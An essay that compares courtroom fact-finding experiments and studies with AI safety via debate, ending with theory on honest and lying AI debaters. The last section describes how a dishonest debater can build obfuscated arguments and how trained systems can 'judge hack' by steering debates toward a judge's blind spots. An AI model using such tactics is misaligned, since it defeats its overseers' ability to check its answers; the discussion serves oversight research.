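Block and Parker's referees may have had trouble because their task was complicated. Economists have therefore tested sceptical inference in much simpler games. In Jin, Luca and Martin's *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), a sender sees a number from 1 to 5 and either shows it to a receiver or stays silent. The sender cannot lie. The receiver guesses the number. The receiver earns more when the guess is more accurate, and the sender earns more when it is higher.

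In theory, the unravelling described earlier should lead every sender with a number above 1 to show it, and receivers should treat silence as a 1. In practice, senders showed high numbers and hid low ones, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. Suppose receivers guess 2.5 whenever they see nothing. Senders with a 1 or a 2 then do better by staying silent, and if those two numbers are equally common, the receivers' guesses about silent senders are too high by 1 on average.

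The senders predicted fairly accurately how receivers would respond to silence, so hiding low numbers was a sensible strategy. Receivers were too trusting without repeated feedback on their guesses. That is worrying for courts, because a juror may hear one case in a lifetime and never find out whether the verdict was right. Even a professional judge seldom learns what a silent party was hiding.

Making the setting more familiar doesn't seem to help. In related experiments, receivers remained about as naive when economists let participants consult each other or presented the numbers as hygiene ratings. Senders were partly responsible, because those with middling results often hid them even though showing them would have paid better. Silence was therefore a less definite signal than it is in the theory.

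These games have one sender and no rival with a reason to show the low number. They show why a judge might need a rival, but they don't test how well one would do.

### Competing experts

In *Nothing But the Truth?*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2008) directly studied competition between experts. The experts made statements to people acting as jurors, who then decided. Game theory predicted that this competition would not produce useful testimony.

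The experts told the truth often enough to improve the jurors' decisions. Penalties for lying or a threat of verification further improved both the testimony and the decisions. One likely explanation for the first result is that many people dislike lying even when nobody will punish them. In Vaccari's model, this dislike would count as a cost of lying. A professional witness whom a lawyer has chosen from dozens of candidates may not dislike lying as much.

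The improvement was uneven. In *Competition in the Courtroom* (2009), Boudreau and McCubbins compared sophisticated and unsophisticated participants on easy and difficult problems. Competing testimony alone did not bring the unsophisticated participants up to the level of the sophisticated ones, or make people as good at difficult problems as at easy ones. This is a serious limitation, because courts call experts mainly when a problem is too difficult for the judge.

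Studies of mock jurors, who read or watch a trial and give a verdict, point to a similar weakness. Kovera, in *Expert Evidence*, summarises several in which one expert relied on badly designed research. Opposing experts identified the flaws when asked to testify, but the jurors mostly responded by trusting experts less in general, without getting better at telling good research from bad. Cross-examination didn't seem to help them notice the flaws either.

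A general loss of trust can do harm, because when one expert is right and the other is wrong, a juror who discounts both falls back on whatever she believed before. Kovera's summary suggests that λ, Froeb and colleagues' term for the court's ability to tell two readings apart, is low for questions of scientific method, and that adding an opponent does little to raise it.

Experiments in which advisers face no penalty for lying about several things at once are also discouraging. According to Battaglini, biased advisers can reveal everything in a certain kind of decision with several parts. Vespa and Wilson tested that kind of decision in the laboratory in *Communication with Multiple Senders*. In some settings the whole truth came out, but usually only part of it did. The advisers exaggerated roughly as one version of the theory predicts, and the decision-makers, who followed various rules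 of thumb, often failed to correct for the exaggeration.

In several of these experiments, the arguing works better than the judging. Rivals find flaws, follow up clues and are more truthful than they have to be. The judges make too little use of what they hear, and they are even worse at drawing conclusions from what the rivals leave out.

### Would real lawyers and judges behave differently?

Practising lawyers have more to gain than first-year law students from hiding a document, but they also have more to lose if it is found, including clients and their licence. It is therefore hard to say whether using students makes the adversarial procedure look too honest or too dishonest. Experience probably matters more for judges. Jin, Luca and Martin's results suggest that repeated feedback would make people more sceptical when someone withholds information, but experience without feedback might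 only make them more confident.

The artificial facts are perhaps a bigger difficulty. In the tavern experiment, a fact was a sentence that eight other law students had rated as good for Adams or good for Zemp. Nobody could forge it, dispute it or cross-examine a witness about it. Both sides also paid the same prices for facts, unlike a patient and a hospital. The students worked in separate cubicles, and the experimenters matched many of them into pairs only afterwards, so no lawyer ever answered another lawyer's argument.

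This leaves out much of what people praise in adversarial procedure, including rebuttal, and much of what they complain about. The experiments are most informative about fairly narrow questions, such as whether people keep looking when their evidence is bad, or whether people draw the right conclusion from silence. They provide little evidence of how often an actual court gets the facts right.

### A procedure that feels fair

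Thibaut and Walker's most influential finding is about whether people accept a decision, rather than whether the decision is correct. In an experiment they published with LaTour and Lind in 1974, both winners and losers of a laboratory dispute thought the procedure was fairer when they controlled, through their lawyers, how their side of the case was presented. The judge still made the decision, so participants valued control over the evidence and arguments rather than over the decision itself.

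In *Procedure*, LaTour, Houlden and colleagues compared preferences in more than one country and argued that a democracy can identify acceptable procedures only by considering how participants see them. That is a reasonable test of acceptability. A patient who loses after telling her story may accept the ruling and get on with her life, while one who never got to speak may appeal or ignore it. But a patient who has been heard can accept a wrong decision as easily as a right one.

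Ratings of fairness also depend on the rater's role and on which side the evidence favors. In the 1973 experiment, law students working for the court thought a partisan opponent less fair than a neutral one when the evidence was balanced or went against the opponent, but saw no difference when it supported the opponent. Those acting as advocates thought a partisan opponent less fair only when their own evidence was weak.

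Thibaut and Walker eventually built the distinction between truth and acceptance into a general theory, which Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, reviews and criticises. The theory separates disputes about what is true from disputes about who should get what. They thought a neutral decision-maker should control the investigation in disputes about truth. In disputes about who should get what, they thought the parties should present their own cases, because people know best what they have contributed and what they stand to lose. So although their experiments are among those most often cited in favour of adversarial procedure, they did not recommend it for finding out facts. A lawsuit over careless medical treatment usually involves both kinds of dispute, since the court has to establish what the doctor did and then decide what the patient's suffering is worth.

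## What do real courts show when the sides are unequal or the experts are hired?

The law students in the tavern experiment all paid the same prices for facts. In Philadelphia in the late 1990s, a private lawyer defending a poor client on a murder charge received a flat $1,333 for preparation if the case ended before trial and $2,000 if it went to trial. He had to ask a judge for money to hire an expert or investigator. A public defender earned a salary, shared the case with a second lawyer, and could use the office's investigators and its budget for experts.

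### Every fifth murder defendant

A lawyer's effect on a case is usually hard to measure, because clients choose lawyers and lawyers choose cases. In Philadelphia, a court clerk kept a log of poor defendants charged with murder and assigned every fifth one to the public defender. Judges appointed private lawyers for the others. *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (Anderson and Heaton, 2012) compares the results for 3,157 defendants charged between 1994 and 2005.

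By their formal arraignment, only 59% of defendants assigned to the public defender still had one, and 15.5% of the others had switched to one. Anderson and Heaton therefore compared defendants by their original assignment, which was close to random, and scaled up the difference to account for the switching.

For example, 19.5% of defendants assigned to the public defender received life sentences, against 26.2% of the others, a difference of 6.7 percentage points. But the assignment raised the chance of actually having a public defender by only about 44 points. If the assignment affected sentences only through which lawyer a defendant had, having a public defender lowered the chance of a life sentence by 6.7/0.44, or about 15 points. The table shows estimates adjusted for the defendants' backgrounds and charges.

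| Outcome | Average for those assigned a private lawyer | Estimated effect of having a public defender |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty of any charge | 80.1% | 3.7 points lower (may be chance) |
| Guilty of murder | 56.5% | 11 points lower |
| Life sentence | 26.2% | 16 points lower |
| Expected time in prison | 11.0 years | 2.6 years less |

The result for murder convictions is fairly weak, because it is statistically significant only with the adjustments, and not after a correction for testing many outcomes at once. The result for life sentences remains significant after that correction. It also holds among people charged in the same case, who faced the same police work and often the same witnesses.

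Public defenders seem to have achieved much of this by avoiding trials. Their clients were 21 percentage points more likely to plead guilty, probably to lesser charges in many cases. A private lawyer earned up to $400 a day in court but nothing extra for the long conversations it can take to persuade a frightened young client to accept a deal. One of these lawyers described "defense lawyer syndrome", in which a lawyer working alone comes to think his case is much stronger than it is. Some students in the tavern experiment made the same mistake.

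In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, advocates work hard because they are paid for winning, but neither the public defenders nor the appointed private lawyers in Philadelphia were paid that way. Anderson and Heaton interviewed twenty judges and lawyers, and attributed the difference in the two groups' results to time, money, colleagues and independence. The judges who appointed private lawyers had crowded dockets and limited budgets, and some interviewees thought these judges preferred lawyers who didn't slow things down. Anderson had once worked for the public defender's organisation, so the interviews should be treated with some caution, though this is less of a concern for the court records.

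### How much does the lawyer matter elsewhere?

Philadelphia's fees were unusually low, so the gap there may be unusually large. In the Bronx, two defence organisations work in the same courts, and the timing of court shifts largely determines which one a defendant gets. One is a traditional legal aid office, and the other offers "holistic" defence, which also tries to help with problems such as housing and addiction. *The Effects of Holistic Defense on Criminal Justice Outcomes* (2018) covered more than half a million cases and found that holistic defence made no difference to conviction rates but made a custodial sentence 16% less likely.

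In *Attorney Value-Added and Racial Disparities in the Criminal Justice System*, Mikdash, Hoekstra and Oh (2026) compared 180 private lawyers assigned from a rotating list to minor criminal cases in Travis County, Texas. They rated each lawyer by how often clients' charges were dismissed. About 53% of all charges were dismissed, and moving from a lawyer at the 10th percentile to one at the 90th raised the chance of dismissal by about 6 percentage points.

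The better lawyers would be hard to pick out in advance. They tended to have less experience and were less likely to have attended a top law school, and the characteristics Mikdash and colleagues could observe explained only 8% of the variation in quality. Lawyer quality mattered about twice as much for Black defendants as for white ones.

Providing a lawyer earlier may make only a modest difference. Naufal, Patterson and colleagues (2025), in *The Causal Impact of Counsel at First Appearance*, ran randomised trials in two Texas counties, giving some defendants a lawyer at their first hearing. Bond amounts fell in one county, but the effects on release before trial were limited.

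### Better for the client, or closer to the truth?

These studies measure what happened to the client. Mikdash and colleagues define a good lawyer as one who gets charges dismissed, because defendants want that, and they note that society's interests may be broader. By this definition, a lawyer scores equally well for getting charges dismissed whether the client is guilty or innocent.

Suppose the Philadelphia estimate is right, so that 26 of 100 defendants with private lawyers get life, compared with 10 of 100 similar defendants with public defenders. Because the assignment was close to random, about the same number in each group deserved life. If 10 in each group deserved it, at least 16 of the private lawyers' clients received sentences that were too harsh. If 26 did, at least 16 of the public defenders' clients received sentences that were too lenient. If the number was in between, both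 groups contained mistakes. In every case, at least 16 of the 200 sentences, or 8%, were wrong, but we can't tell from the data which ones.

If each defendant has one correct sentence, a court that gives different sentences depending on the lawyer must sometimes be wrong.

A judge or jury cannot easily correct for a weak lawyer. If the defence calls no psychiatrist, the reason may be that none would have helped, or that the court refused to pay for one. It is reasonable to infer that missing evidence would have hurt a side only when that side could have obtained it, so drawing this inference against a badly funded defence punishes the client for being poor.

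### Does an expert lean towards whoever is paying?

Lawyers choose experts who are likely to agree with them, so a disagreement between two hired experts doesn't show that being hired changed either one's opinion. Murrie and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, separated the effect of being hired from the effect of selection in an experiment with 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists.

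In a study by Murrie and colleagues, forensic experts attended a two-day workshop in exchange for agreeing to do paid consulting work, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*. The researchers led some experts to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Everyone got the same four files on real sex offenders and scored each offender on two standard measures of risk.

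Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest gap was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a gap that size means a prosecution expert would score the same offender higher than a defence expert about 73% of the time, rather than the 50% expected with no gap. The two groups' scores still overlapped a good deal, so the result doesn't mean that every expert was biased.

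The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* reports that the bias was much larger on the more subjective measure. That measure requires judgements about things like remorse, while the other relies mostly on facts such as age and previous convictions. Rules that leave less room for judgement seem to reduce experts' bias toward the side that hired them, although they can't cover every question an expert has to answer.

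In a real case, the lawyer also chooses the expert, and the expert may hope for more work. The experiment included no such selection, so the gap between opposing experts in court is probably wider.

These biases do not reliably cancel out, because a poor defendant may have no expert, and the judge then hears only a score biased towards the prosecution.

### One neutral expert, or two in the same room

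An obvious remedy is for the court to choose the expert, as German courts do. American federal judges can do this but rarely do. Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging of the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, surveyed trial judges for *Court-Appointed Experts* (1993). Only about a fifth of the judges had ever appointed an expert, and more than half of those had done so only once. Many were reluctant to interfere with the parties' control of the case, and often they didn't learn that they needed help until it was too late to arrange it.

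The judges who had appointed experts almost always decided in line with the experts' advice. This may mean the advice was good, but it also means that choosing the expert can come close to choosing the result. A neutral expert has no client to please but may belong to one side of a scientific dispute, which is hard for a judge who needs an expert to notice. The parties' own experts are still useful for criticising the court's expert.

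Australian courts developed another method, called concurrent evidence or, informally, hot-tubbing. The parties' experts first meet without the lawyers and write a joint statement of where they agree and disagree. They then testify together. The judge takes them through the disagreements one at a time, and the experts can answer and question each other directly.

Hearing the two experts together should make it easier for a judge to compare their readings of the evidence. In an ordinary trial, the patient's expert may testify days before the doctor's, and lawyers decide which questions each has to answer. An expert may also be more careful in front of a colleague who can spot a bad argument immediately. But experts may still favor the side that hired them, and a confident speaker may be more persuasive than a hesitant one who is right.

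The evidence for the method is mostly the opinions of people who have used it. The legal scholar Hazel Genn evaluated a small pilot in Manchester, England, where judges and lawyers were mostly positive and thought it saved time. Nobody knew the correct answers in those cases, so the pilot couldn't show whether the judges made better decisions.

A simpler idea that follows from Murrie and colleagues' experiment is to hide from experts which side is paying, so that they can't lean towards it. The American legal scholar Christopher Robertson has proposed that an intermediary hire experts this way. The paying side could still decline to use an unhelpful report, so the judge might need to know how many experts it had consulted.

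### What must each side hand over?

Even an excellent lawyer can do little without the relevant documents. In ordinary American civil cases, discovery lets each side obtain material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case, so a hospital may have to hand over notes that help the patient who is suing it. In many English civil cases, a party must disclose documents that hurt its own case even if the opponent doesn't know they exist. American prosecutors have a constitutional duty to give the defence important evidence in its favour.

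These duties partly replace the assumption in Milgrom and Roberts's model that a rival already has the unfavourable test results. Courts enforce them with fines, orders and sometimes an instruction that the jury may assume missing evidence was unfavourable to the side that failed to produce it. The duties are hard to enforce when nobody outside the company knows what is missing.

Cost is another obstacle. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, an American employment case, many of the relevant emails were on backup tapes that were expensive to restore. The court first had a sample restored to see how useful the emails were likely to be. It then allowed a larger search but made the employee pay part of the cost.

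An American court can also dismiss a lawsuit before discovery if the complaint doesn't contain enough facts to make the claim plausible, and the missing facts may be in the defendant's files.

### When the company has the evidence

Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, found a recurring problem in lawsuits over AI and other automated systems. People challenging a system have to explain why they need to see inside it, but often can't do so until they have seen inside it. The paper reports that such cases often stall before trial.

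In *Mehrara v. Canada*, a visa applicant challenged a refusal by an immigration officer who had used Chinook, a program that displays applicants' details in a spreadsheet and offers ready-made reasons for refusal. The applicant's lawyer wanted to know whether this had narrowed the officer's thinking. But the department deleted the spreadsheets daily, and the court treated the program as an organisational tool and considered the officer's working notes irrelevant. It ruled that the technology had not constrained the officer's reasoning, although the applicant never had the material needed to show otherwise.

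Criminal defendants have had similar trouble with TrueAllele, a program that estimates how strongly DNA evidence points to a particular person. In 2015 a California appeals court refused to let a defendant's expert examine the source code, partly because published articles described the method. But two programs that follow the same published method can still differ in important details. Cen and colleagues found 24 proceedings in which the parties disputed access to TrueAllele's code, and courts declined to order disclosure in 21.

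A New Jersey court ordered disclosure of a DNA program's source code in *State v. Pickett* (2021). The prosecution relied on seven published studies of the program's accuracy, but the program's developer had written six of them and had been involved in the seventh. The defence could also point to FST, another DNA program based on a similar method. An examination of FST's code had uncovered a design choice, missing from the published description, that could overstate the case against a defendant.

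The defence knew about FST's problem only because a court had ordered the release of its code in an earlier case. That disclosure gave the defence a clue, and in Block and colleagues' experiments the adversarial procedure did better when the deserving party had a clue to what the other side was hiding.

Plaintiffs can sometimes choose a claim that depends less on hidden evidence. In a lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth, patients' families alleged that a program was effectively deciding who received care after leaving hospital. The company said the program only guided doctors. The families could continue with a breach of contract claim because UnitedHealth's policies promised that doctors would make these decisions.

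Money also helps. A visa applicant could hardly afford a dispute like the one that followed when *The New York Times* and other newspapers sued OpenAI over the use of their articles. OpenAI gave the newspapers two virtual machines for searching its training data. After the newspapers' side had spent more than 150 hours on the work, the programs and search results on one machine were lost. The *Times* blamed OpenAI's engineers, and OpenAI blamed the way the newspapers had used the machine. OpenAI later agreed to do more of the searching itself.

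Cen and colleagues chose cases from their own knowledge, a casebook, news reports and legal searches, so their sample can't be used to estimate how often claims fail for lack of access. Some of the claims may also have been wrong. If only the company can prove what its system did, a court that never examines that evidence can't tell which claims are valid.

They propose that judges weigh the benefit of each request against its risk to the company, and let the company offer a safer kind of access that would serve the same purpose, such as letting the other side test a system without seeing its code. A company that cared more about secrecy than about winning could refuse access and accept that the jury might assume the evidence would hurt its case. This would be a sound use of sceptical inference, because the court would know that the company had the evidence. Shin's argument that the burden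 of proof should fall on the side more likely to have the proof also supports this approach.

### Would German procedure do better?

The American legal historian John Langbein argued in *The German Advantage in Civil Procedure* (1985) that the United States should let judges, rather than lawyers, take charge of gathering the facts. He thought this would avoid much of the expense of discovery, witness coaching and the battles between hired experts. He reported that American trial lawyers called their expert witnesses "saxophones" because the lawyer plays the tune.

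Langbein also thought that a bad lawyer does less damage in Germany, because an active judge can ask the question the lawyer forgot. The Philadelphia results make this argument more attractive, although they come from criminal cases and he was writing about civil ones. He relied on a career system that promotes good judges to guard against lazy or hasty ones.

Replying in *The American Advantage* (1987), Samuel Gross largely accepted that German procedure is more efficient but doubted that efficient litigation is always good. Slow, expensive lawsuits give people a reason to settle their disputes or leave them alone. If a reform halved the cost of each lawsuit but doubled their number, the country would save nothing.

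This is a reasonable warning about cost, but expense is a poor way to screen claims because it discourages a patient with a strong claim and little money more than a company with a weak claim and a large legal budget. Gross's argument also doesn't settle which procedure gets the facts right more often. In another reply, subtitled *A Plea for More Details and Fewer Generalities in Comparative Scholarship*, Ronald Allen and colleagues (1988) made the more basic complaint that Langbein's comparison was too broad to support his conclusion.

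### Why can't we just count the mistakes?

Counting a court's mistakes requires knowing the truth independently of the court, but outside the laboratory the best evidence is usually what the court has already heard.

Comparing how often plaintiffs win doesn't show which country's courts are more accurate. German judges demand more certainty than American ones in civil cases, so the same claim may fail in Germany and succeed in the United States even when both courts follow their own rules correctly. The cases that reach judgment also differ. Most American civil lawsuits end without a trial, and those that remain may be unusually close or bitter. If a country's clear cases settle early, its judges are left with harder ones and will make more mistakes, even if they are as good as judges elsewhere.

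Successful appeals are also a poor guide, because appeal courts in many systems mainly correct legal errors and seldom rehear witnesses. DNA tests have shown with little doubt that some convictions were wrong, but only where someone kept a sample and had a reason to test it. A country may find more wrongful convictions only because it looks harder for them.

Disagreement between judges and juries at least gives a minimum error rate. For *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked judges in about 3,500 American criminal trials how they would have decided the case. Judge and jury agreed 78% of the time. If every case has one right verdict, one of them was wrong in each of the other 22%, so their error rates average at least 11%. The true average could be much higher, since both may have been wrong in cases where they agreed.

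Researchers could test part of Langbein's argument in a similar way if a German court assigned lawyers by rotation, as Philadelphia did. They could then see whether it mattered less which lawyer a defendant got there than in Philadelphia. A smaller difference would mean that the German court's decisions were more consistent, but they could still be wrong.

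## Why might the truthful side have an advantage when two AI systems argue?

Courts developed their rules over centuries, and nobody can easily count how often they get the facts wrong. The designers of an AI debate write the rules themselves, so they can ask mathematically whether the truthful side will win if both sides argue as well as possible. Irving and colleagues described a game in which it does, at least in theory. Much of the later theory is about what happens when the debaters or the judge are imperfect.

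### How the game works

In an AI debate, two systems answer the same question and argue in short turns until a judge picks the winner. The systems learn from many such verdicts, and after training they can answer new questions without a debate.

Suppose two systems debate where a traveller should go on holiday, one arguing for Alaska and the other for Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer, until Alaska's advocate points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bali's advocate replies that an express service takes only two weeks. They continue until one has no reply that would change the judge's mind.

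The two sides pick a single line of argument and follow it to the end, so the judge never hears most of what could be said about Alaska and Bali. A system that switches to Hawaii halfway through should lose, because it has given up defending Alaska.

The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A liar has to keep a false story consistent with everything the judge can check, while the opponent needs to find only one place where it fails. Irving and colleagues tried this informally by having two people argue over whether a photograph showed a cat or a dog. The judge could not see the photograph, but each person could reveal one pixel. If the liar says that a green spot is a blade of grass and not a cat's eye, the opponent can reply that grass would also show green above or below it. The liar then needs another lie to explain why there is no green there, and eventually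 the two disagree about a pixel that the opponent can reveal. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie once people knew how to play.

### Adding up 1,024 numbers

A dispute over a long sum shows the advantage more exactly. The numbers add up to 50,000, but the liar says 50,007, and the judge has no time to check the sum.

The judge asks the liar for the total of each half of the list. The true totals are 24,600 and 25,400. If the liar gives both correctly, the judge can see that they don't add up to 50,007. So the liar has to misstate at least one total, and says the second half adds up to 25,407. The opponent, who has added up the numbers, points to that half. The liar must now divide those 512 numbers into two blocks of 256 and give totals that add up to 25,407, which again means misstating one of them.

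After ten halvings, only one number is left. The liar has to say it is 19, but the judge looks at the list and sees 12. The judge has done ten small additions and looked at one number out of 1,024.

Spreading the error over both halves doesn't help the liar, because the opponent can then attack either one. If the side giving the totals is truthful, a lying opponent can only lead the judge to a number that turns out to be right. Doubling the length of the list adds one step, so a list of a million numbers takes about twenty steps.

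### What perfect debaters could prove

Irving and colleagues generalise this with a result from complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time or memory they require. A computation takes polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. If that power is three, a question of 100 symbols takes about a million steps. Trying every possible string of 100 zeros and ones takes about 10³⁰ steps, far too many to carry out. Polynomial time is therefore a rough stand-in for what a judge could do in practice.

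PSPACE is the set of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A computer can reuse memory, so a problem may need little of it and still take longer than the age of the universe. Perfect play in a game of Go with a limit on the number of turns is in PSPACE.

As far as anyone knows, a judge limited to polynomial time can't solve most such problems alone. One adviser helps when there is a proof the judge can check, such as a finished timetable with no clashes. Two opposed debaters help much more. Irving and colleagues show that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge who reaches the right answer if both debaters play perfectly.

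The reason is that every such problem can take the form of a game:

there is a move x₁ such that, for every reply x₂, there is a move x₃ such that … the judge accepts the final position

One debater chooses the moves after "there is", and the other chooses the moves after "for every". The first debater always has a winning move if the whole statement is true, and the second always has one if it is false. The judge looks only at the final position, much as a beginner can count the score after a Go game between two masters without understanding their moves.

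The PSPACE result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and don't expect real AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

They also ran a small experiment in which the judge was a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. With six random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar each chose three of the pixels, and the liar had to name a false digit in advance, it was right 88.9% of the time. Accuracy fell to 74.4% when any wrong digit counted as a win for the liar. Commitment also helps the honest side in the sum example, where the liar has to state a total before the opponent starts asking about the parts.

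### How much does the judge have to read?

A human judge has limited time. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked out how little of a debate a judge needs to read. One debater writes out every step of a calculation, and the other points to one step it claims is wrong. The judge checks only that step.

They measure reading in bits, each of which is a zero or a one. It takes about 20 bits to identify one step out of a million, and three more to check it. In general, a calculation with s steps requires the judge to read at most

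log₂(s) + 3

bits. For a trillion steps, this is about 43. Most of the reading is just finding the right place, and the check itself is a single piece of simple logic.

The judge can't read much less than this. Someone who reads 20 bits, choosing each one based on what came before, could end up reading any of only about a million bits. If the answer could depend on any of a million bits, the judge must read about 20 of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every problem an efficient debate can decide, the amount the judge needs to read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. But they assume the debaters have unlimited computing power, and leave open whether the result holds without it. They also don't know whether debates between real language models behave this way.

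### An argument that is wrong somewhere

In the sum example, the opponent always knew which half was wrong. If it had known only that the total was wrong, it would have had to guess at each step. Its chance of guessing correctly ten times in a row would have been 1 in 1,024, no better than checking one number at random.

Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can often deliberately construct an argument whose conclusion both debaters know is false, though neither knows which step is wrong. They had people debate physics problems in front of human judges, and improved the rules whenever a dishonest debater found a way around them, but they found no remedy for these "obfuscated arguments".

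One illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers made by multiplying two secret primes. A quick test proves that the number has smaller factors without finding them. A liar who denies this picks some number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. The opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which without doing some of the work of finding the factors. The difficulty of that work makes such numbers useful for secret codes.

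There is a general recipe. To defend a false conclusion, the liar picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false and that neither side can settle. The liar then claims that

- A is true, and
- if A is true, the conclusion follows.

Suppose a liar defends a false conclusion by claiming that some statement A, which looks undecidable, is true and that the conclusion follows from it. Exactly one of these two claims is wrong. The first is wrong if A is false, and the second is wrong if A is true. The liar can then defend each claim by splitting it in the same way with another statement that looks undecidable. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, of which exactly one is false, and nobody knows which.

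If a judge rejects any long argument that the opponent says is flawed, a liar can defeat a true argument by insisting that it contains a mistake somewhere. Whether the argument is true or false, the judge sees something complicated that one debater trusts and the other doesn't. Every step the judge checks in a true argument is right, but so is almost every step in a false one. Barnes and Christiano tried writing out some true arguments about physics and had about 30 steps before they were halfway through. For the truthful side to win, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure about an individual step, which they thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

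An expert who knows the answer may still be unable to find the flaw in an opposing argument, because experts often know things from experience. A physicist may be sure how a ball on a string will move because she has solved many similar problems, but that experience doesn't help her find the wrong line in an argument she would never have made. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% confident about many more things than they could explain to a layperson step by step. If the same is true of AI systems, debate may fail to bring out much of what they know.

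They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would probably find any flaw in it. The argument must therefore be short, or robust enough that only many mistakes would make its conclusion false.

### Debaters with limited computing power

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) drops the assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. In its version of debate, the debater arguing for the correct answer always has the higher expected reward, even if it can use only polynomial time. "Doubly" means that both the honest debater and the judge can work efficiently.

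The honest debater must still be able to work through the whole argument for its answer in that time. It can easily do this for a sum of 1,024 numbers, but not when it recognises the right answer and can't explain why it is right. So this version avoids obfuscated arguments by covering fewer problems.

The 2023 paper also addresses a problem with randomness that Irving and colleagues had left open. Suppose two debaters disagree about the likely result of 1,000 coin tosses, and the liar presents a sequence with 900 heads. Any single toss could have landed heads, so the opponent can't point to an impossible step, even though the whole sequence is extremely unlikely. Checking one step at a time, which works for a calculation without randomness, therefore fails here.

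In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate, which covers more problems. One system, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true, so it can express doubt without knowing exactly where the mistake is.

This works only for stable arguments, in which small errors in the parts don't change the conclusion. An argument that requires 1,000 separate claims to be true is not stable. If each claim is independently 99.9% likely, the chance that all of them are true is about 37%, but it rises to about 90% if each claim is 99.99% likely.

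*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes two further weaknesses. First, the guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the debaters may still be dishonest on a small fraction of them. Second, the estimator has a winning reply to every dishonest strategy, but that reply may depend on the strategy in a complicated way. Training a system to find the right reply to each kind of lie is harder than training it in one method that always works.

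### Making fragile arguments lose

Li and colleagues propose simpler rules for the same kind of problem. The first debater divides its claim into smaller ones. The opponent can then either dispute one of these or show that the argument is too fragile, in which case the first debater loses.

One example is a claim that the judge should accept if most of the sound papers in a field support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and the first debater says that 66 of them are sound and support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 are sound and support it, so the debater has misdescribed at least 17 of the 66. An opponent who doesn't know which ones can pick one of the 66 at random and have about a one in four chance of catching the lie.

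If the first debater instead says that 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, a single misdescribed paper could change the result, and the opponent might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the proposed rules, the opponent can win just by pointing out this weakness.

The disputed paper may rest on further evidence, so the debate may have several levels. If the opponent has a one in four chance of success at each of three levels, it catches the lie in one debate out of 64 on average. Repeating the debate about 190 times raises the chance of catching the lie at least once to 95%. Checking everything would mean examining up to 99 × 99 × 99 items, or nearly a million.

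Under these rules, honest play is each side's best strategy on every question, whatever the other side does. However, a debater with a true but fragile argument also loses. Mathematical proofs are often fragile, since one wrong line can invalidate the whole proof. In effect, the rules place the burden of proof on whoever offers the argument and require more than a bare majority of the evidence.

Li and colleagues prove that no set of rules can handle fragile arguments substantially better if it treats the judge as a black box, meaning it uses the judge's answers but nothing about how the judge arrives at them. All the earlier theory treats the judge this way too. Further progress probably requires knowing more about the judge, or finding kinds of fragile argument in which debaters can reliably locate the flaws.

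### A judge with a blind spot

The guarantees also hold only if the judge answers the last small question correctly. Suppose the judge of the 1,024 numbers always misreads one smudged 1 as a 7. The liar can overstate the total by 6 by counting that 1 as a 7. The opponent correctly leads the judge to the smudged 1, but the judge reads it as a 7 and rules for the liar. The liar can win this way every time, even though the judge reads 99.9% of the numbers correctly.

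If the judge instead misread one number in 1,024 at random, the lie would go undetected only one time in 1,024. *AI safety via debate* had already raised the worry that people judge arguments by their prior beliefs, and Voudouris, in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, develops it into a more general objection. When a judge makes systematic errors, debaters can use the process that reduces a large question to a small one to steer the argument towards a small question that the judge gets wrong.

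Researchers call it judge hacking when a system learns in training to win by exploiting the judge's errors. Judges may not realise this is happening. In the experiment in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), for example, very few judges noticed any bias.

Voudouris suggests a jury as a partial remedy. If each judge is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of eleven judges is right about 92% of the time. But if the question touches on a common misconception and each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 25% of the time, so the jury makes a shared bias worse. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* similarly distinguishes noise in people's answers, which can be removed by asking often enough, from errors they all make, which remain.

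Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that Voudouris and two co-authors argue that the crucial test is how a jury does on the worst question a debater can steer it to. A jury with an excellent average record could still do badly on that question. Varied judges should help, because a dishonest debater then has to find a mistake that most of them make.

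### How is this different from a court?

Irving and colleagues think legal argument is a useful comparison, because experts in court also explain difficult matters to people who know much less. But a lawyer whose client is in the wrong still has to argue for the client. In their version of debate, each system chooses its own answer, and both can choose the same one, so neither has to lie. Experimenters often assign the answers anyway, to test whether a judge can resist a well-argued wrong answer.

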